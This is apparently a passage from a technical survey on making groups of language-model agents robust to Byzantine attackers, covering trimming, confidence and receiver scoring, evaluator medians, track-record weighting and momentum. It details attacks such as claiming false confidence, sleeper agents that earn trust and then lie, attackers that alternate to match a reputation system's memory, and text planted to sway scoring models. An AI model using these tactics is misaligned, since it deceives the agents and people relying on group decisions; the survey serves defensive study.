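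The main experiment had 30 trials per setting, and the tests of temperature, run length and wrong values of f had ten. A perfect score in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%, and a perfect score in ten with one as low as about 72%. Anand and Pappas also counted any common value as valid, without checking whether it lay in the honest range. Their results therefore support the claim that filtered models agree, but not the claim that attackers cannot influence the value they agree on.

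Anand and Pappas also tested the filter on a network in which not every agent hears every other. They checked every case to confirm that the network met the theoretical condition for up to four attackers. Prompts alone worked well here, and the filter added little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's many links. That explanation is doubtful, because a complete network has even more links and prompts alone did badly there.

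### Why success beyond the bound is no contradiction

With 15 honest agents, the bound n ≥ 3f + 1 allows up to seven attackers. The filtered agents continued to agree when there were more than seven. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that, for any given method, some adversary can defeat it beyond the bound.

Six agents with f = 2 are one fewer than the bound requires. Suppose two of the four honest agents hold 0 and the other two hold 1. In every round, both Byzantine agents send 0 to each agent in the first pair and 1 to each agent in the second. An agent in the first pair receives four zeros and two ones, discards two values at each end and is left with two zeros. An agent in the second pair is likewise left with two ones. The values stay in the honest range, but neither pair changes its value, so the two pairs never agree.

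If the Byzantine agents must send everyone the same values, such as two zeros, all four honest agents receive the same list, apply the same rule and adopt 0 after one round. The honest agents would still agree with any number of attackers, provided every agent receives the full list and code computes the result.

Each attacker in the experiment by Anand and Pappas sent the same value to all the other agents, so it could not equivocate. The attackers also pushed towards the extremes, unaware of the filter. Values inside the honest range would survive the trimming, but the agents would still agree at once if the attacker could not equivocate and code computed the average. An attacker that stays inside the honest range may do better against agents that let a language model choose the value, but the experiment included no such attacker and none trained against the filter.

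Using the filter beyond the bound therefore requires preventing equivocation. A shared message board that shows every agent the same proposals would do this if the attackers cannot tamper with it.

### Trimming once, at a trusted counter

If a trusted program collects all the proposals, it can trim and average them in a single round. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) studied how accurate this is when experts report "yes" or "no" and the program must estimate the probability that "yes" is correct. Up to k of the experts are adversaries who know the truth, see all the other reports and coordinate.

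The program counts each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, discards the k lowest and k highest reports, and averages the rest. For example, if seven of ten experts say "yes" and k = 2, five "yes" and one "no" remain, so the estimate is 83%, compared with 70% for a plain average.

Guo and Kong compare each rule with an ideal observer who hears only the honest experts and knows how their errors are related. If the penalty is the distance between the estimate and the truth, trimming has the smallest worst-case disadvantage of any rule. The proof assumes that all honest experts are equally accurate and that the share of adversaries, γ, stays below a limit that depends on this accuracy. The part of the disadvantage due to adversaries grows roughly in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ), which is six times as large at 30% as at 10%. Adding experts does not reduce this part if the share of adversaries stays the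 same.

Trimming cannot protect a yes/no vote from attackers, however, because the same side still leads afterwards. For example, removing two votes from each end turns 7–3 into 5–1 and 4–6 into 2–4. A false "no" is not an outlier when honest experts also say "no". Trimming works only when the answers lie on a scale and the honest ones are close together.

Text answers have no highest or lowest value, so a filter must first score them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, every agent rates the answers it receives instead of relying on the senders' own ratings.

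## Weighing answers by confidence or by checking their content

An answer's score can come from its sender or from the agents that read it. Asking the sender takes little computing, but a Byzantine sender can report any score it likes. Scoring by readers takes more computing and depends on how well they judge. Rules of both kinds use only the current task, so an agent planning a sleeper attack gains no extra weight by behaving well on a hundred earlier tasks.

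### Confidence reported by the sender

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), a rule that attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. The confidence comes from one of two probes. With the prompt-level probe, the model states a number after its answer, using a prompt that defines what each range of numbers means. The hidden-level probe averages the model's internal activations over the whole answer, compresses them to 256 numbers and feeds these to a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the best classifiers were wrong about 15% of the time.

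The group then decides in two stages:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

The second stage averages the confidence scores for each answer, so the number of agents backing an answer has little effect. If six agents back "35" with confidence 0.90 and one backs "41" with 0.95, the answer is 41. One agent can therefore overrule six others, whether it is an expert correcting their mistake or a liar.

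### What "six malicious agents in seven" measured

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works with six malicious agents in a group of seven, whereas n ≥ 3f + 1 allows only two. But the six "malicious" agents in their experiments were weaker models that tried to answer correctly, and nothing falsified their confidence, so they were honest agents and f was zero throughout. With the prompt-level probe, the "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, and the "honest" agent was the newer GPT-4o-mini. With the hidden-level probe, the "malicious" agents used Llama 3 and the "honest" agent used Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters.

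Each test used ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one badly. In the hidden-level tests, the agents' average starting accuracy was 14.29%, or one in seven, as it would be if the stronger model were always right and the weaker one always wrong. When every agent could communicate with every other, all of them ended with the right answer on GSM8K and on XSTest, which checks whether models can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. The result was the same with 14 weaker agents out of 15, but the copies ran one model with the same random seed and almost no randomness, so the extra eight probably added little difficulty.

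The prompt-level results are less impressive. On GSM8K, between 59% and 70% of agents had the right answer before any exchange. At 70%, nearly five of the seven were right on average, so at least four in ten of the "malicious" agents' answers must have been right. A fully connected group finished with 90% of questions right, but so did a pilot group with the same mix of models, in which agents only read each other's answers and revised their own. On XSTest, the pilot group got 80% right, while the group that used stated confidence got 30%.

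These figures measure how often a group finds the right answer when most of its members are weak. They cannot be compared with the bound n ≥ 3f + 1, which concerns agreement under attack.

No rule based only on the agents' reports could withstand six real attackers among seven agents. Suppose the honest agent reports "35, confidence 0.9" and the six attackers each report "41, confidence 0.9". The reports would be identical if the right answer were 41, the six were honest and the seventh were lying. A rule that treats all agents alike must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

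### Letting each receiver do the scoring

An attacker can defeat CP-WBFT by claiming a confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected group, every honest agent that reports less than 1.0 then adopts the attacker's answer in the first stage, even if a plain count would have rejected it by six votes to one. The hidden-level probe prevents this only if a trusted program runs the model and reads its activations. An attacker that runs its own model can send any number and claim it came from the probe.

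*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the sender's confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs. The scoring prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself first and then compare.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a maximum of F.
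4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then writes a new answer or keeps its old one.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose F = 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the three lowest-scoring answers. If it had scored its own answer 0.3, it would have discarded only the two lowest. A trimming filter removes both the highest and lowest values, but SAC removes only low-scoring answers, so a wrong answer that earns a high score is always kept.

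The method is expensive. With seven agents and six rounds, it takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote.

SAC also requires an (F + 1)-robust network, as LeBlanc and colleagues define the term. Each agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after filtering. If no more than F neighbours are Byzantine, every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. The condition also ensures that some agent's answer can still reach everyone else through a chain of neighbours after filtering. A network of seven agents can be at most 4-robust, so F can be at most 3.

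Neither property guarantees that the honest agents will agree or be right. The scores are only the receiver's opinion, and the agent whose answer reaches everyone may be the attacker. LeBlanc and colleagues required a (2F + 1)-robust network when an honest agent may have F attackers among its neighbours, because a filter can discard F honest values and keep the attackers'. For F = 3, such a network must have at least 13 agents.

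### The false-confidence attack

The same paper tested both methods against an attacker that submits an answer a weak model had given to an unrelated question, and claims a confidence of 1.0 whenever the rule requires a confidence score. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker, with F = 3 because the paper counts weak models as Byzantine too. The test on HMMT-25, a set of problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, used four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers.

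The last two columns give the share of problems on which most honest agents ended up with the right answer. Ranges cover different network layouts.

| Problems | Strong agents' accuracy at the start | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the MATH benchmark | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 83–85% | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
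| HMMT-25 | 100% | 10% | 93.3% |

On AIME, a single attacker reduced the share of a group's strong agents with correct answers from about three quarters to zero. This is strong evidence against relying on the confidence that senders report.

The case for SAC is weaker. On HMMT-25, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before they exchanged any messages. A simple vote on all the agents' first answers would have been right every time, by at least four to three, so six rounds of SAC did slightly worse than no discussion. The benefit is clearer for weak agents. With small open models on the 500 MATH-500 problems, SAC raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42–44% to 55–60% and the strong agents' from 68% to 71–72%.

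The attack was also easy for SAC to handle, because a receiver that solves the problem itself can readily see that an answer to a different question is wrong. An attacker that knew about SAC would send a plausible but wrong solution to the actual problem. Since the scoring prompt contains the neighbour's answer, the attacker could also add text meant to influence the scoring model. Even confusing that model may help, because the code records 0.5 when it finds no number in the model's reply, and that is better than the score for an obvious error.

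The paper acknowledges that it tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one attack behaviour. It also warns that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in debates against an attacker trained to persuade. Accuracy fell from about 68% to 36.8% with SAC and 32.3% with CP-WBFT.

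### Separate evaluators and a robust average

In DecentLLMs, a system by Jo and Park, workers answer the question independently, and evaluators rate every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their ratings through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation, so they all compute the same result. There is no leader for an adaptive adversary to target. In simulations, a decision took about 221 seconds however many agents were Byzantine, while leader-based designs took longer with each bad leader.

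DecentLLMs treats each evaluator's five ratings as a point in five-dimensional space and combines the evaluators' points by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single criterion, this would be the ordinary median. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) explains why this is safer than averaging. If a fixed share of judges is biased, the average's error grows with the bias, and adding judges does not reduce it. The geometric median's error stays limited as long as fewer than half the judges are corrupt.

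When scores have a maximum, however, the geometric median's advantage over a plain average can be small. Jo and Park published the scores, out of 100, that eight honest evaluators gave to ten answers to one question. The best answer received a total of 710 points, and the Byzantine worker's answer received 181. If Byzantine evaluators joined the group and gave that worker's answer 100 and every other answer 0, it would win under a plain average with six of them, by 781 points to 710, and under the geometric median with seven.

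The Byzantine answer in that test was also easy to mark down, because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. A more careful attacker would promote an honest worker's mistake. One wrong answer had received 643 points from the honest evaluators. If a single Byzantine evaluator gives it 100 and the other answers 0, it wins on the average, by 743 points to 710. It also wins on the ordinary median of the totals, by 85 to 84. The five-dimensional median might give a different result, but it offers no general protection. It limits how far attackers can move a score, and a small change is enough to reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores.

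Honest evaluators often disagree widely, which makes such close results more likely. Their total scores for another wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94. Jo and Park recognize that this disagreement leaves room for attackers and suggest letting evaluators debate their scores, but a debate would also let Byzantine evaluators try to persuade the others.

Honest evaluators can also fail together. Acharya and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between the failures of different language-model judges. If three honest evaluators out of nine share a weakness that favours a wrong answer, two Byzantine evaluators are enough to give that answer a majority.

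DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting, but they did not run those votes. They assumed that the leader's answer would be about a third or half of the way down the ranked list of answers. The comparison therefore shows that the top-rated answer is usually better than one from the middle, but it does not show whether DecentLLMs beats a simple majority vote.

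### Checking whether the reasons agree

Agents may give the same verdict for different reasons, and an attacker may support the right verdict with a false argument. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol meant to certify the reasons as well as the verdict. In their experiments, ten agents, two of them Byzantine, decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and explained why.

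An encoder turns each explanation into a vector, and explanations with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. If at least 2f + 1 agents (five here) give the leading verdict and the vectors of their explanations lie within 0.65 radians of a central one, the agents sign a certificate that covers both the verdict and a summary of the explanations. If the explanations differ too much, the certificate can cover the verdict alone.

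Xu and colleagues proved that the extra check for matching explanations does not let the group certify more decisions with the same guarantee. A verdict that leads by more than f votes must also lead among the honest agents, since f Byzantine votes cannot account for the whole lead. To get an equally firm guarantee from matching explanations, the protocol needs more than (n + f)/2 of them, or at least seven out of ten. Seven agents on one side leave at most three for any other verdict, so the lead is at least four and the plain vote count would certify the same decision. On 50 claims, the two rules certified the same ones, 72% when the attackers could not see the honest answers first and 64% when they could.

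The looser thresholds that the protocol normally used allowed it to certify a verdict on a tied vote. On one claim, five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "supported". Both Byzantine agents chose "supported", tying the vote 5–5. The protocol's published tie-break order put "supported" first, and the five explanations for it were similar enough, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. An attacker who reads the specification can plan for this. Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of certified claims from 90% to 88%.

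The check on explanations also failed at its main purpose. Xu and colleagues generated attacks that kept the right verdict and cited real evidence but exaggerated the conclusion or replaced the argument with an unsupported one. In a test on ten claims, 70% to 100% of each type of attack entered the group whose explanations the protocol certified.

A larger experiment used 200 attacks and 400 honest explanations, with thresholds that rejected 5% of the honest ones. The encoder caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks. A much simpler method, which compared an explanation's words with those that more than half of the other agents had used, caught between 38% and 80%. The encoder did badly because honest explanations varied widely. About a tenth of them were more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while typical attacks were only 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A radius wide enough to keep 90% of honest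 explanations would also accept most attacks.

A stricter answer format helped more than a better filter. When agents had to answer a factual question in at most six words, the typical distance of honest answers from the centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while attacks stayed about 0.69 radians away. Honest answers were then nearly identical, so a program could compare them directly without an encoder. This test covered only eight claims and used cruder attacks. Word overlap is also vulnerable to an attacker who copies the honest agents' vocabulary but reverses the meaning, an attack Xu and colleagues did not test.

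### Can the sender set its own weight?

Anyone choosing one of these rules should find out whether a sender can set the signal that decides its own weight.

| Signal | Can the sender set it? | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Yes | Claim 1.0 |
| Hidden-level probe run by the sender | Yes | Report a false reading |
| Word overlap with the other agents | Largely | Copy their vocabulary |
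| Score from the receiver | Only indirectly | Write a wrong answer that the receiver's model accepts |
| Median of evaluators' scores | Only indirectly | Mislead or corrupt enough evaluators to change the ranking |
| Result of a mechanical check | No, if the check is sound | Find a flaw in the check |

If senders can set the signal that weights their answers, a plain vote count is safer because it limits each attacker to one vote. If they can influence the signal only indirectly, protection depends on how well the receivers judge answers. An attacker with a copy of the receivers' model can privately search for a wrong answer that scores well.

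Scoring is most useful when a right answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose seven agents must find a root of an equation, and a trusted program substitutes each proposed root into the equation. One honest agent with the right root is enough, even if the other six are Byzantine, because the program does not count votes or rely on the agents' confidence.

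## Weighing votes by past record: update rules and their guarantees

Often nobody can check an answer when the group votes, but the correct answer becomes known later, as with weather forecasts or price predictions. If the same agents vote on many such tasks, a trusted counter can record how often each agent is right and give more weight to those with better records. An agent can exploit this by building a good record and then lying.

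### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose agents answer a yes/no question independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and whoever counts the votes knows each agent's chance p of being right. The best rule gives each agent the weight log(p/(1 − p)) and chooses the answer with the larger total. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

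The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If an agent is right 90% of the time, it is nine times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. If the votes are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and a 70% agent has a weight of 0.85. One 90% agent therefore outweighs two 70% agents that disagree with it, but not three.

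An agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its vote carries no information. An agent that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it names. For example, an agent that is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its "yes" is as strong evidence for "no" as a "no" vote from an agent that is right 80% of the time.

Stan and Napoletano used such weights in groups of three language models. In their attack experiments, only 18–24% of a corrupted member's moves supported the right answer, compared with 55–66% for genuine members. The rule gave the corrupted members negative weights, and the group was sometimes more accurate under attack than without an attack. About 25 questions with known answers were enough to fit the weights.

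A negative weight is safe only while the agent keeps lying. An attacker with a weight of −1.39 can mislead the group by telling the truth. Setting negative weights to zero loses some information but prevents this attack. Stan and Napoletano also point out that the rule works only if the bad behaviour appears in the questions used for fitting, continues unchanged afterwards and stays with the same agent. A sleeper behaves well during fitting, so it keeps its high weight until somebody fits the weights again.

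### Halving a weight after each error

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, gave a rule that needs neither known accuracies nor independent errors. All n agents start with a weight of 1, and the counter repeats two steps for every task:

1. It adds up the weights behind "yes" and behind "no" and announces the answer with the larger total.
2. When the right answer comes out, it halves the weight of every agent that was wrong.

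If the best agent makes m errors, the group makes at most about 2.41(m + log₂ n). To see why, suppose the group has made M errors. Each time, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and halving that part removed at least a quarter of the total. The total started at n, so it is now at most n(3/4)ᴹ. The best agent alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total:

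(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ, so M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

The proof uses only arithmetic on the weights, without assumptions about how the votes or the right answers arise, so it holds even against an adaptive adversary that sees every weight before choosing its next votes. It also doesn't require an honest majority. If nine of ten agents are Byzantine and the tenth makes five errors in 1,000 tasks, the group makes at most 20 errors.

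The bound is weak when even the best agent is often wrong. If that agent errs on 21% of a long series of tasks, the group can err on more than half of them without exceeding the bound. A milder penalty lowers the bound slightly over a long series but raises it for the early tasks. For ten agents, halving an agent's weight after each mistake gives a bound of about 2.41m + 8 group mistakes, where m is the number of mistakes the best agent makes, while multiplying the weight by 0.9 gives about 2.05m + 45.

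No deterministic rule can guarantee the group an error rate below twice that of its best agent. Suppose one agent always says "yes", another always says "no", and an adversary can decide which answer is correct after seeing what the group will announce. The adversary can make the group wrong every time, although one of the two agents is wrong at most half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid this limit by following one agent picked at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The group's expected error rate can then come arbitrarily close to the best agent's. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that the best randomized rule's bound on expected errors is half the classic deterministic bound, apart from negligible terms. Randomizing helps only if the adversary cannot predict which agent will be picked.

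### The sleeper attack

Suppose a group has nine honest agents that are each right 70% of the time and one sleeper that always knows the right answer. After 100 tasks, each honest agent has made about 30 errors and the sleeper none. If each error halves an agent's weight, the sleeper now has about 2³⁰, or a billion, times the weight of each honest agent and decides every vote alone.

The sleeper now lies every time. Its weight halves after every task, while an honest agent's weight halves after three tasks in ten on average. After t lies, its weight is 2^(30 − 0.7t) times that of a typical honest agent, so the two are equal after 30/0.7 ≈ 43 tasks. The honest agents can overrule it slightly sooner because their weights add up. If they split 6–3 in favour of the right answer, the six win once the sleeper has told 41 lies. Until about then, the group is wrong nearly every time, whereas a plain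 count of the ten votes would have been right 73% of the time.

The group's errors never exceed the bound. Over the first 100 tasks, the sleeper makes no errors and the bound is eight. Each lie then adds one error to the group's count and one to the sleeper's, and the sleeper's error raises the bound by 2.41. After 40 lies, the group has made at most 48 errors and the bound is 104. The bound is based on the agent with the fewest errors over the whole series, and after 140 tasks that is still the sleeper, with 40 errors to the honest agents' 42.

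Any rule based on total error counts takes 43 tasks to restore parity, but the sleeper's lead before then varies greatly from rule to rule. The third column of the following table assumes that the honest agents err at their average rate.

| Rule | Sleeper's weight relative to one honest agent's after 100 tasks | Lies before a 6–3 honest majority can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Halve after every error | about 1 billion | 41 |
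| Multiply by 0.9 after every error | 24 | 28 |
| Halve only when the group is wrong | at most 256 | at most 10 |
| Refit log-odds weights after every task | 5.6 | 8 |
| Halve, but keep every weight at 1% of the total or more | at most 91 | 7 |

An easy precaution is to halve weights only when the group itself is wrong, and Littlestone and Warmuth show that the same error bound holds. An agent then loses no weight for errors in votes that the group gets right. The sleeper's perfect record limits the group to eight errors in the first 100 tasks, so no honest agent's weight is halved more than eight times in those tasks.

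Log-odds weights limit the sleeper's lead because they grow slowly as a good record gets longer. A perfect record would give an infinite weight, so the calculation adds one right and one wrong answer to each agent's count. The sleeper's weight is then 4.6 and an honest agent's is 0.83. At first the sleeper wins unless the honest agents split at least 8–1 against it, but its weight falls quickly because its first few lies greatly raise its estimated error rate.

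### What a floor costs

Littlestone and Warmuth also studied a rule that stops halving a weight once it falls below a set fraction of the total. With ten agents and a threshold of 2%, no agent's weight falls below 1% of the total, because a weight is halved only if it is at least 2%. The sleeper can therefore hold at most 91% of the total weight, and reaching parity takes about nine lies instead of 43.

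*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) presents related methods, including fixed-share, which takes a small share of each agent's weight after every task and divides it equally among the other agents. This also prevents any weight from falling close to zero. The methods have a stronger kind of guarantee because they compare the group with the best sequence of agents, such as the sleeper for the first 100 tasks and an honest agent after that. If the best sequence changes agents k times and has a total loss of L, one of the methods adds a loss of order k log n + k log(L/k), however many tasks there are.

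This protection weakens the guarantee on the group's errors even when nobody attacks. With the 2% threshold, Littlestone and Warmuth's bound rises from 2.41(m + 3.32) to 4.27(m + 6.64). If one agent never errs (m = 0), the group may make up to 28 errors before it follows that agent reliably, compared with eight without a floor. The thresholds must also add up to less than half the total weight. In a group of 100, a floor of 1% would make all the weights equal, and the records would have no effect.

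A floor also discards useful history. A lead of 91 to 1 disappears after six or seven halvings, so an agent that has been the best for years loses its lead after making seven more errors than a rival. Such a short record is not enough to tell a good agent from an average one. If one agent is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the worse agent has the better score over the last ten tasks 22% of the time and ties another 18%. Over the last 100 tasks, it has the better score only about 4% of the time.

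### Attackers that alternate

A sleeper can also stop lying before it has lost all its weight, rebuild its record and attack again. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for reputation systems in language-model debates. For weighted voting in general, mathematicians have studied a group with one honest expert, who is right with probability μ, and one malicious expert, who knows the right answer. The group announces the weighted average of their votes, where 0 is "no" and 1 is "yes", and its loss is the distance between that average and the right answer.

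*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) proved that a malicious expert that must choose in advance when to lie can hardly do better over many rounds than to lie every time. An expert that always lies soon has almost no weight, so the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as if the honest expert decided alone.

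An expert that adapts can do more damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) gives a simple strategy in which the malicious expert lies whenever the two experts' weights are equal. If the honest expert was right, the malicious expert's share of the weight falls from a half to a third. The malicious expert then tells the truth until the honest expert errs, which makes the weights equal again. For μ = 0.7, this strategy raises the average loss from 0.30 to 0.335. No adaptive strategy can push the average loss above 1 − μ², or 0.51, in the long run.

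The adversary's gain comes from the change in weight after one error, so a milder penalty reduces that gain. If the counter multiplies weights by 0.9 instead of halving them, the same strategy adds only about 0.006 to the average loss. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an adaptive version of the weighting rule is the best possible in the long run. Etesami and colleagues also show how to compute the most damaging adaptive strategy for N tasks in time proportional to N³, so a designer can check a particular penalty exactly.

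### TrustGuard's asymmetric memory

Treating falls and rises in performance differently makes alternation more expensive. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, did this for peer-to-peer networks, in which machines rate each other after every transaction. An agent's trust value combines its current rating R, an average H of its past ratings and the difference between the two. One of their simulations used these weights:

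trust = 0.2R + 0.8H + c(R − H), where c is 0.05 for a rise and 0.2 for a fall

An agent with a perfect history drops from 1 to 0.6 if it cheats throughout the current period, while one with the worst possible history rises from 0 to only 0.25 if it behaves perfectly.

If a vote counter used these trust values as weights, with R as the share of right answers in the current period, the sleeper would start the attack with a weight of 1, against 0.7 for each honest agent. After one period of lying, its weight would fall below theirs. It would lose its lead this quickly mostly because trust is capped at 1. The cap also gives an excellent agent little more influence than an average one.

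The history term can also give more weight to bad periods. Srivatsa and colleagues tested an average that weights each past period in inverse proportion to its rating. For four periods rated 1 and one rated 0.1, this average is 0.36, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary average.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured the average gap between how well an attacker behaved and how much trust it received, where a larger gap is worse for the attacker. Against an attacker that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods, memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods produced gaps in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the simulation with the longest memory also gave history more weight than the one with the shortest. They conclude that an attacker who knows the length of the memory will alternate with exactly that period to minimise the gap.

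Storing a long history for every agent takes space, so TrustGuard keeps recent periods in detail and older ones as averages over 2, 4, 8 and more periods. Eight stored numbers then cover about 256 periods. When only the last ten periods were stored, an agent that had cheated for 100 periods recovered its reputation after ten periods of good behaviour. The longer memory delays this recovery, but about 256 periods of good behaviour still erase the record of cheating.

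### Small biases repeated every round

A rule with a long memory helps an attacker who behaves honestly for a long time before attacking, but some attacks succeed only because a rule ignores past rounds. The clearest case is distributed training, in which several workers train one model together. In each round, every worker uses a small random batch of data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. A server combines the gradients, sometimes with a median or a trimming filter to limit the influence of Byzantine workers, and updates the model. Even honest workers' gradients differ, because their batches differ.

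Byzantine workers can hide a small bias within this natural variation and repeat it in every round. Suppose there are 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and the true gradient for one parameter is 0. Honest reports scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The Byzantine workers always report −1, which doesn't stand out because about one in six honest reports is lower. The median moves to about −0.32. Over 100 rounds, the random errors in the median mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 3, while the bias adds up to 32.

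*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that this weakness affects every rule that ignores which worker sent which values in earlier rounds. The median and the trimming filter are both such rules. On some training problems, such a rule leaves an error at least proportional to the share of Byzantine workers and to the variance of the honest gradients, however long the training runs.

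They repair this by having each worker send a running average, known as momentum, instead of its latest gradient:

new average = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × previous average

With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. The standard deviation of the honest reports falls from 1 to about 0.07, so a worker that keeps reporting −1 is 14 standard deviations from the centre. To stay hidden, the Byzantine workers must report values much closer to the honest ones, and the same attack then moves the median by only about 0.02.

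Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges when the server combines these averages with a sufficiently robust rule. They proposed one such rule, centred clipping, which limits how far each worker can pull the result away from the previous round's. Their proof for centred clipping covers groups with up to 10% Byzantine workers. They tested larger shares by training an image classifier with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine (11 for one type of attack). Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases. The attackers used four known methods and did not adapt to centred clipping, so the proof is better evidence of robustness to new attacks than the experiments are.

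### When workers switch sides

Momentum relies on the same workers staying Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set can be Byzantine in every round, their impossibility result applies to all rules, with or without memory. A worker that has just become honest still sends an average that contains its earlier false gradients, much like agents in the mobile models that still hold planted values after the adversary releases them.

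Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, tested how often workers can switch between honest and Byzantine behavior before momentum fails. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 17 workers and drew a new random set of eight Byzantine workers every K rounds. Training failed at K = 100 with momentum parameter β = 0.99, but still worked well at K = 20 with β = 0.9. This fits the length of momentum's memory, about 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9. Dorfman et al. also constructed an attack that defeats momentum by changing which workers are Byzantine in only about √T of T rounds.

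Their own method, DynaBRO, averages many gradients within a single round and carries no worker's history into the next. In each round, the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Every worker computes 2ᴶ gradients. The server applies its robust rule three times: to the workers' first gradients, to their averages over half the batch and to their averages over the whole batch. It then calculates:

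estimate = result for one gradient + 2ᴶ × (result for the whole batch − result for half the batch)

Large batches are rare, but the factor 2ᴶ exactly offsets their rarity, so the estimate has as little bias as if every worker had computed about T gradients in every round. Each worker actually computes about log₂ T gradients per round on average, or about 13 for a run of 10,000 rounds.

Workers can switch between honest and Byzantine behavior any number of times between rounds, provided fewer than half are Byzantine at any time. A mid-round switch is more dangerous because the correction's factor of 2ᴶ can magnify a false gradient. The server therefore drops the correction if the whole-batch and half-batch results differ by more than honest variation would explain. With this safeguard, DynaBRO tolerates mid-round switches in about √T of T rounds (on the order of 100 in 10,000) without slowing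 its rate of convergence. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of affected rounds.

In the test with handwritten digits, DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable even when the Byzantine set changed every five rounds. In a second test, on colour photographs, each of 25 workers could turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. DynaBRO did much better than momentum when many workers were Byzantine at once, including rounds in which they were the majority, but momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better when few were. Dorfman and colleagues gave every method the same total number of gradients, so DynaBRO made fewer updates. They also left out the safeguard, so only the proof supports the claim about changes within a round.

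## Past-record weighting in groups of language-model agents

Weighting agents by their past votes requires knowing which of their answers were right. With language models, the right answers may never be known, so designers use a substitute, such as a judge model's assessment or test questions with known answers. The weights can fail because the substitute is wrong, or because attackers change their behaviour once they have gained high weights. Most experiments test only attackers that lie from the start.

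### Credit assigned by a judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, let a judge model keep the record. Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each question, the judge gives the group's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates the share c that each agent contributed to it. The scores then change by this rule, in which η sets the speed of learning:

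new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r)

For the next question, a coordinator model reads the agents' answers together with their scores and writes the group's answer.

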